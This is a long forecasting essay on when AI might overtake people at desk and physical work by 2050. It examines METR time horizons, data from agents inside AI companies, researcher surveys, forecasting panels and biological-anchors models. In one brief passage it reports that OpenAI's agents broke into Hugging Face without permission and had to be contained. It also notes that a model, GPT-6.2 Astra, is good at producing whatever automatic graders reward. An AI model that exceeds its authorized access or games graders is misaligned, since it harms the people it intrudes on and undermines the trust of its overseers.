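The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first time horizons for that model, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours. An employer who could accept only one failure in five would have to limit it to tasks less than a tenth as long.

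The formula also gives the horizon for an employer who wants still higher reliability. At 80% success, (*t*/*h*)ᵇ has to equal 1/4, and the two published figures then make *b* about 0.58. At 99% it has to equal 1/99, which puts the horizon at about seven seconds. That number is unreliable, because a few ambiguous or badly marked tasks could easily produce it. But it is still a reason not to treat the headline figure as the length of job that AI can be trusted with.

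METR also lacks enough hard tasks for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 times are estimates. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR could tell that the model's horizon was long but couldn't say how long. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as Lee reports.

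The choice of tasks matters even for older models. When METR changed its task set, its time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models were the same. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an important part of the original curve, from two to four hours, seems to have rested on only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's estimated horizon by training on such contests, even if the model became no better at other work.

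### Is human time the right measure?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the collection of tasks and much of the original technical report, but they reject the method's underlying premise that the time a person needs for a task is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. They joke about whether a model can circle the *r*'s in "strawberry". A child can do it in seconds, but language models became notorious for getting such things wrong. Marcus and Davis also complain that METR's blog and tweets dropped the report's careful qualifications.

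Marcus and Davis are right that no single time horizon covers all human activity. A system that can do five-hour programming tasks may still fail at a five-minute conversation with an angry customer. But the time a task takes people is still a useful measure of difficulty for software. Among METR's tasks, the ones that take people longer tend to be harder for the models, and later models can do longer ones. Marcus and Davis's objection is best read as a limit on where the numbers apply.

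Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. Many of the tasks are unrealistic, as METR acknowledges. A program has to be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgement. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on scarce resources, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Witkin adds that METR took its human completion times from a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers.

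The second complaint affects the horizon lengths more than the trend. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon in the table would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. That is possible, because an expert's knowledge of a particular codebase probably saves more time on a long project than on a ten-second task.

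Witkin's complaint about realism is harder to answer by collecting more METR data. If messy work needs abilities that tidy tasks don't test, the horizon could keep doubling while AI improved much more slowly at people's actual jobs. Finding out whether this is happening requires looking at how AI performs in those jobs.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

Until September 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could check this properly. OpenAI then published data on how often its agents completed real research tasks of different lengths, Google DeepMind released a similar chart, and OpenAI published a fuller version in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He estimates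 that, for the same level of ability, METR's method would give task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of that gap comes from differences in human expertise. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own work, and Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, real work would explain only the remaining three- or fourfold difference. Naam also compares real data with an extrapolation from a capability index, not with METR measurements of the same models, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the direction of the gap.

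OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the underlying success rates.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below the roughly 16 hours METR reported for a model from the spring. But the success rates still doubled or nearly tripled in seven months.

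The rates may even understate the improvement. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, mentions OpenAI's warning that staff may change which tasks they hand over as the models get better. If researchers give a better agent harder work, its success rate can stay flat while its ability grows. There is also no human success rate for comparison, and a researcher who tried the same tasks once, with the same instructions, would presumably fail at some of them too.

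Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments to train and test models and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. According to the staff who worked on OpenAI's latest models, most of the important ideas behind them still came from people, though one said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

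Even so, OpenAI's researchers find the agents extremely useful. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the respondents may be biased because they work for the company that sells the agents. But an agent that fails half the time can be well worth having if a researcher can run four at once and quickly spot the failures. In the same way, AI could produce the research speed-up that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes and still be unable to replace the researchers.

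### Other desk work

AI research is an unusual kind of desk work, and AI companies have trained their models heavily for it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is closer to an ordinary job. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. Epoch is one small research organisation judging its own tasks, so the result can't settle how AI would do as a bookkeeper or an architect. But a model that could do practically every desk job should be able to do Epoch's work too.

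Companies report better results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) lists its scores on tests that resemble professional assignments. In one test, the model has to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

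Requiring five correct answers out of five is a sensible way to test reliability, because an analyst who gets a different total each time is not much use. If all the questions were equally hard, a score of 62.5% would correspond to getting about 91% right on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). The remaining error rate of about 9% would be worrying in accounting work.

Users have been less impressed than the scores suggest. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback. He says the model can solve extremely hard problems yet struggle to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an automatic grader will reward. His evidence is a collection of users' reactions, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. But it fits Witkin's complaint, since a test with a fixed goal and an automatic score doesn't measure how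 well a model works out what the user wants, which is where Astra seems weak.

### Physical work

Robots are much further behind. Industrial arms have long been faster and more precise than people at repetitive jobs such as welding car bodies, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. But people narrowed both problems first, by bringing each part to the same place in the factory and by limiting where the taxis may drive. Home carers and electricians deal with different rooms, faults and people every day, and no robot on the market can take over either job.

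Companies' impressive videos of humanoid robots folding laundry or loading dishwashers can't show how many attempts failed, and sometimes they don't show what the robot can do alone. At a Tesla event in 2024, people remotely controlled some of the humanoid robots that mingled with guests. Robotics also has no widely accepted series of measurements like METR's for software, so claims about robots' rate of progress are much harder to check.

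Physical work is also harder to train for. Language models learned from trillions of words on the internet, but it has no comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass. A program can easily check thousands of attempts at a proof, while a person has to clean up when a robot breaks glasses in practice. Simulations help, but robots trained in a simulated kitchen often have trouble in a real one.

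### Which kinds of overtaking have happened?

AI has overtaken people at many individual tasks. It surpassed them at chess decades ago and at research-level problems with checkable answers in 2026. It has probably also surpassed them at resolving open mathematical conjectures, although the best-documented case involved a very able mathematician as well as Claude.

AI has not overtaken people at desk work, which would require it to match experts in about 99% of remote jobs. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and no model met Epoch's standard for its own staff. The threshold is about whether jobs still need a person, and nearly all of them do, although one could call it partly met because AI does a growing share of the tasks within many jobs.

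The all-work sense is unmet for the same reason, since it includes desk jobs. Even a surprisingly good robot would not change that.

AI also does not largely determine what happens in the world. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July without anyone's permission, so AI can already act against its owners' wishes. But people then contained the agents and changed how they trained and tested them. Researchers still choose most of the ideas behind new models, and although Claude outpaced Alpöge, he decided which problem to work on.

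## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

Surveys and forecasting panels collect forecasts of when AI will be able to do practically all desk work. The forecasts come from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have never campaigned about AI. Their dates are decades apart, though they have mostly been moving earlier.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known early survey, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025, first published in 2016). The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. The paper's summary gives the 50% date as 2040 to 2050. Matching a typical human in most professions is a much lower standard than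 matching experts in practically all of them.

The sample was lopsided. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. People who go to AGI conferences presumably tend to think AGI is on its way. They were also more likely to reply, with a response rate of about 65%, compared with 10% among members of a Greek AI association. The AGI group gave 2040 as the 50% date and the Greek group gave 2050, so the choice of whom to ask could move the result by about a decade.

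Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found a similar difference when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). Those at the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years (by about 2043), and 99% within 50 years (by about 2068). Because respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, a forecast for "every task" depends heavily on the few tasks that people think will be hardest.

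Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, the longest such series. The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts gives some respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, and gives others fixed years and asks for the probabilities (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It then fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement calls (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

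*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* was published in September 2026 and has the newest survey results, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

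The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest one. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The biggest change was a twelve-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between them. Researchers seem to have been reacting to surprises more than foreseeing them. They also answered the newest survey before nearly all the results that made news in 2026, including the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

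Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it was impossible. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. A system could meet that definition and still perform worse than experts in many jobs.

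Two-thirds of the respondents thus thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must have held both views. These don't necessarily contradict each other, since a breakthrough could come next year, though nobody can plan when one will happen. The two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random.

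### Two questions that should have the same answer

In each round, AI Impacts asks some respondents about the full automation of labour instead. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should arrive no later than HLMI, but the two sets of answers differ widely. The table combines figures from Portfolio, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported the 2023 survey.

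| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. According to Portfolio, the survey researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wordings may explain part of it.

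One plausible cause is what respondents have in mind when they answer. In 2023, the 774 people who got the full-automation question had to say beforehand when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Picturing a surgeon at work brings to mind obstacles that the words "every task" don't. Some respondents may also have thought about when hospitals would actually replace their surgeons, although the question told them to ignore that.

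Researchers' forecasts for 2050 depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. In 2023, they gave HLMI, which is defined by tasks, a 50% chance by 2047, so slightly more than that by 2050. They gave full automation, which is defined by jobs, a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A smooth curve through those two points gives roughly 20% by 2050.

People with firm views about a date wouldn't move it by 69 years because a question was worded differently. Most AI researchers have probably never worked out when machines will be able to do everything, and they produce a number when a survey asks for one. Their answers still partly reflect how impressive they find current systems and how hard they think the remaining problems are. But there is no good reason to quote only one of the two dates, 2047 or 2116. Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to the two questions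 and showing how widely individual researchers disagree. A simple average of the two 2023 figures for 2050 is about 35%.

Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids most of this problem. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, HLMI by 17 years and full automation by 66. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved about 26 years further into the future, even though AI was plainly improving. So a change of ten or twenty years between two surveys may mean very little.

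### Forecasters with more time to think

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters, four months to make their forecasts. A survey respondent may spend only a minute on a question. According to Hadshar, participants worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments. The superforecasters still ended up with later dates than most surveys. For example, their median date for AI passing a list of tests was 2060.

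The institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with a separate sample of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who picked an expert at random and fully accepted that expert's view would therefore still be left with a lot of uncertainty.

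The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers to a question about AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if it beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

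The same panel has raised its forecast of AI's impact since 2025. The institute twice asked members to rank AI's likely impact by 2040 against that of earlier technologies. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. The public's answers hardly changed.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first "general AI system" (about 1,900). Both milestones only require passing a list of tests, so they should come earlier than broader ones. Anyone can join Metaculus, and the people who choose to forecast AGI there probably follow AI closely and find fast progress more believable than most people do.

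Easier milestones can't explain all the differences between the forecasts. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task, including plumbing and surgery, more cheaply than people. More than a year later, the institute's experts didn't expect AGI until 2050 even if it came this century, although their definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. A harder milestone can't be more likely than an easier one by the same date, so at least one of these groups must be badly wrong.

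### The panel's chance for 2050

Headlines about the panel's forecast could easily give the impression that its experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. That would leave out the condition attached to the date. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100 at all, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2050 if it did. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or about 40%.

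The same calculation gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and about 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). For superforecasters, the chance is about 40% by 2047, so it would be slightly higher by 2050.

These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, the first member might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The second gives 80% and 20%, and the third gives 95% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 54%, 16% and 47.5%, so the true median is 47.5%.

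If the first member instead gives 50% for the second figure and the third gives 90%, the medians are still 80% and 50%, but the members' overall chances become 30%, 16% and 85.5%, and the median of those chances falls to 30%. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each member's two answers and then take the median of the results. Without the individual answers, "about 40%" could easily be several points too high or too low.

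The question also asks whether the panel will agree that AGI exists, and panelists might take years to accept that a system qualifies while people argue about the definition or wait to see it at work. In an earlier part of the survey, experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the comments below it show that the institute first presented this figure as the scenario's probability, then corrected its report after critics objected. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would answer 23% while giving that scenario almost no chance. The AGI question is less open to this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer still depends on how panelists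 will judge the evidence.

Finally, the definition allows people to remain better at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation. If those tasks were essential, companies would still need some human staff in nearly every job after AGI arrived. The panel's 40% is therefore somewhat high as an estimate for AI overtaking humans at desk work, though the definition also requires AI to reach the 90th percentile in every occupation, which makes the estimate lower than it would otherwise be.

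### Who answers, and what do they know?

Only about 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied to its survey in 2016, and about 10% did in the newest round. If people who find the subject exciting or frightening are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate how soon researchers in general expect HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2023 survey and found little sign of it in most of the groups they compared. Such checks can only use what the researchers know about everyone they invited, such as where people work, so they can't test whether those who didn't reply have different views about AI.

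The AI Impacts sample is probably biased in the other direction too. AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences it is drawn from, so the people who build the most capable systems are probably under-represented. Including them would add better information, but also more people who already expected AGI soon when they took the job.

Predicting when AI will overtake people takes different knowledge from building it. A researcher who improves the way robots recognise objects may be an excellent judge of next year's object recognition. But to predict when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, she also has to know what electricians, negotiators and nurses do all day, how much money investors will keep spending, and how governments will respond. Few researchers have received much feedback on their long-range forecasts either. One would expect the framing effect among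 people with so little practice at this kind of prediction.

Superforecasters have practiced mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. People often do well on those questions by starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting slowly. This method works badly when a technology improves faster than it used to. It might also fail over 24 years, and nobody has scored enough forecasts of that length to know who is good at them.

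### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's questions have now resolved, including when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that both groups of forecasters had thought this unlikely to happen by then, with superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and experts in the subject 8.6%.

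Several later forecasts missed in the same direction, which is much more worrying than one surprise. A single surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because even if someone's 2.3% forecasts are accurate, about one in 43 of those events should happen, and the tournament had 172 questions. People are also more likely to remember and mention the most embarrassing miss.

In an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a coding benchmark for 2026, but it reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

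The panel had a similar experience in spring 2026 when it forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already most of the increase predicted for the year.

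The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, roughly its average pace since 2019. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, would have given a little over six hours. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow, or not to have noticed that it had sped up. But they may have been unlucky, since METR's estimates for the newest models are very uncertain and a single release can produce a jump.

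The panel's forecast for mathematics now also looks slow. In its first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis stands, this happened about a year after the report. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean only about a 6% chance in the first year.

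The older surveys have a more mixed record. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to surpass people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. Language models could write a passable school essay by the end of 2022, but driverless trucks still do only a small part of truck drivers' work, and 2027 now looks optimistic. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022. It didn't arrive, but that doesn't count much against their forecast, because they put 90% of the probability on later dates.

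### From missed benchmarks to 2050

A forecast of AGI combines an estimate of how fast AI is improving with an estimate of how much improvement AGI requires. If experts keep underestimating progress on benchmarks, that can show their first estimate was too low, but it doesn't test the second. Their benchmark errors alone therefore don't establish that AI will overtake people sooner than they expect.

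Suppose AI is progressing twice as fast as the median expert on the institute's panel expected, and that it keeps that pace until AGI. In the 24 years from now to 2050, AI would make the progress she expected to take 48 years, until 2074. The panel's figures imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, so her estimate for 2050 should rise from 40% to more than 60%.

Now suppose she expected AI to master Olympiad problems and coding tests in the early 2030s, but to need another fifteen or twenty years to learn to manage staff, remember commitments and deal with unreliable people. If AI passes the tests five years early but the rest takes as long as she thought, her date for AGI moves from 2050 to about 2045. The chance she gives AGI by 2050 rises by much less, perhaps to between 45% and 50%. If she decides that the tests were easier than she had assumed and are weak evidence of progress on those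 other abilities, she could reasonably leave her date unchanged.

The evidence from real work supports an adjustment between these two cases. AI does far better on tests like METR's than on research tasks from OpenAI's staff, so experts who doubted that test scores would carry over to jobs were partly right. But success on those research tasks also doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, and a panel that hadn't expected this should bring its date forward. The panel's misses are all in mathematics and software, where a program can check the answer. They are a good reason to put the chance of AI overtaking people at desk work before 2050 somewhat above 40%, but a much weaker reason to change a forecast for HLMI, which also requires robots that can do physical work such as rewiring a house.

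## How far would present trends carry AI by 2050?

A forecaster can project the inputs that have made AI better instead of asking people for dates. Companies have trained successive generations of AI with more compute and better algorithms, and the results have improved. Both inputs are still growing fast, and 2050 is more than two decades away. If the growth lasts and keeps having the same effect, AI should be far more capable by 2050 than it is today.

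There is some direct evidence that compute has this effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in how much compute went into training them. Over about a ten-thousandfold range of compute, each doubling lengthened the 50% time horizon by roughly the same percentage. The gains levelled off slightly at the top of that range, though, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

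### How fast the inputs are growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. Together, these two rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

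| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Perhaps 3×, very uncertain | 7.6 months |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same result. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 9,000 hours of chip time in 2024 would need 1,000 in 2026. Multiplying the yearly efficiency gain by the yearly growth in compute gives the growth in "effective compute", about fifteenfold a year on these figures.

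Nobody knows the efficiency figure well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all of about a three- to fourfold gain per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, estimates 16- to 60-fold. At the low end, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold.

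These estimates don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly cheaper models catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, while Tadepalli focuses mainly on the cost of running a model. The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used trends like these to forecast transformative AI. People call her model "biological anchors" because it uses living things to estimate how much computation such AI would need.

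Cotra began with the amount of computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that performs a similar amount. The answer depends on how far ahead the AI has to plan, so she made separate estimates for planning over seconds and over much longer periods. She also made estimates from other comparisons. The largest was based on all the computation that animals' brains had performed over the course of evolution. She weighted the estimates and combined them into a range of possible requirements.

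Next she lowered the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and projected how fast computation would get cheaper and budgets would grow. The forecast date is the first year somebody could afford the training run.

The projected date depends heavily on the growth rate, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the training run needs a trillion times as much computation as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level takes log(10¹²)/log(3.6), or about 22 years, which puts the date around 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than 12 years, which puts the date around 2032.

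Hadshar gives the model's original results as roughly an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought these figures were too high for the near future, since data, testing or regulation could cause delays even if the computation was affordable. She thought they were too low for the distant future, when somebody might have found a completely different approach. She used them as a rough guide for the years in between, which gave her a median of 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

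The 3.6 and 10.7 in the example come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, in which Scott Alexander uses a comparison by John Crox to explain why Cotra's date now looks too late. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold according to Epoch's data. She was close on spending and on the price of computation. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy gains, and then adjusted its estimate downwards. She did warn readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

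Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that models based on compute now mostly point to the 2030s.

Alexander treats this as a good result for the method, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that looks sensible today. But Crox corrected the model's estimate of how fast compute was growing, not its estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs, which nobody can test until somebody builds it. Agreement with today's popular dates is also weak evidence for the model, since those dates could be wrong.

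Critics had attacked that half from the start. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters who don't know how to build AGI can't get a meaningful number by averaging guesses about it. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* doubts that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. It adds that evolution gives no upper limit on the computation needed unless researchers know what range of designs to search, and they don't. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that more than 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate came from nematode worms, and argues that a method that can produce such a number shouldn't be trusted for the other estimates. Alexander replies that the extreme estimates cancel out, so the result barely changes if only the most plausible one remains. This defends the average but doesn't show that the remaining estimate is right.

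The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn made a more practical criticism, saying that the model was overconfident because it used single values for numbers that nobody knew well. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. The model could also have given early dates too high a chance. When Hadshar's team kept Cotra's computation requirement but used superforecasters' figures for some of the other inputs, the chance by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%.

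### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what AI can already do, so it doesn't require a comparison with brains. In February 2026 the best model had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long, so reaching it would take log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven.

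The length of tasks that AI can finish has kept to its trend so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, in which GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Starting from 12-hour tasks in February, a four-month doubling time predicts 40-hour tasks by September, when Astra came out. The match is partly luck, since METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime.

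METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI might therefore reach a time horizon of a year on tasks with checkable answers and still be a poor judge of which tasks are worth doing.

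A more cautious extrapolation starts from real work and requires higher reliability. Naam put the 80% horizon inside OpenAI and Google at roughly 15 minutes or less. From 15 minutes in mid-2026, the horizon would have to grow 8,000-fold, or double about 13 times, to reach 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours at 50% on METR's tests | From 15 minutes at 80% on real research tasks |
|---|---|---|
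| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | Mid-2033 | Mid-2039 |
| 22 months | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 |

Even from the lower starting point, AI would be able to do year-long tasks before 2050 if each doubling in task length took less than about 22 months. Since 2019, doublings on METR's tests have taken less than a third of that time.

It is hard to tell whether AI is improving that fast at real work. Fitting curves like METR's to the success rates that OpenAI published for its agents' research tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16 over the same period, a doubling every 19 months.

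That would be close to the 22-month limit, and it fits Naam's finding that highly reliable work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the estimate is too sensitive to small changes in the data to project to 2050. If the agents' March success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled every eight months. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved.

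The exact rate matters less for 2050 than for 2030. If the horizon doubled every 21 months instead of every 7, the cautious version would have AI completing year-long tasks in 2049 rather than 2034, still before 2050. A forecaster who thinks AI will not overtake humans by then has to expect the trend to stop or become several times slower, or argue that the horizon measures the wrong thing, because AI could finish a year-long research task and still be unable to manage staff or deal with customers.

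### What could slow the inputs

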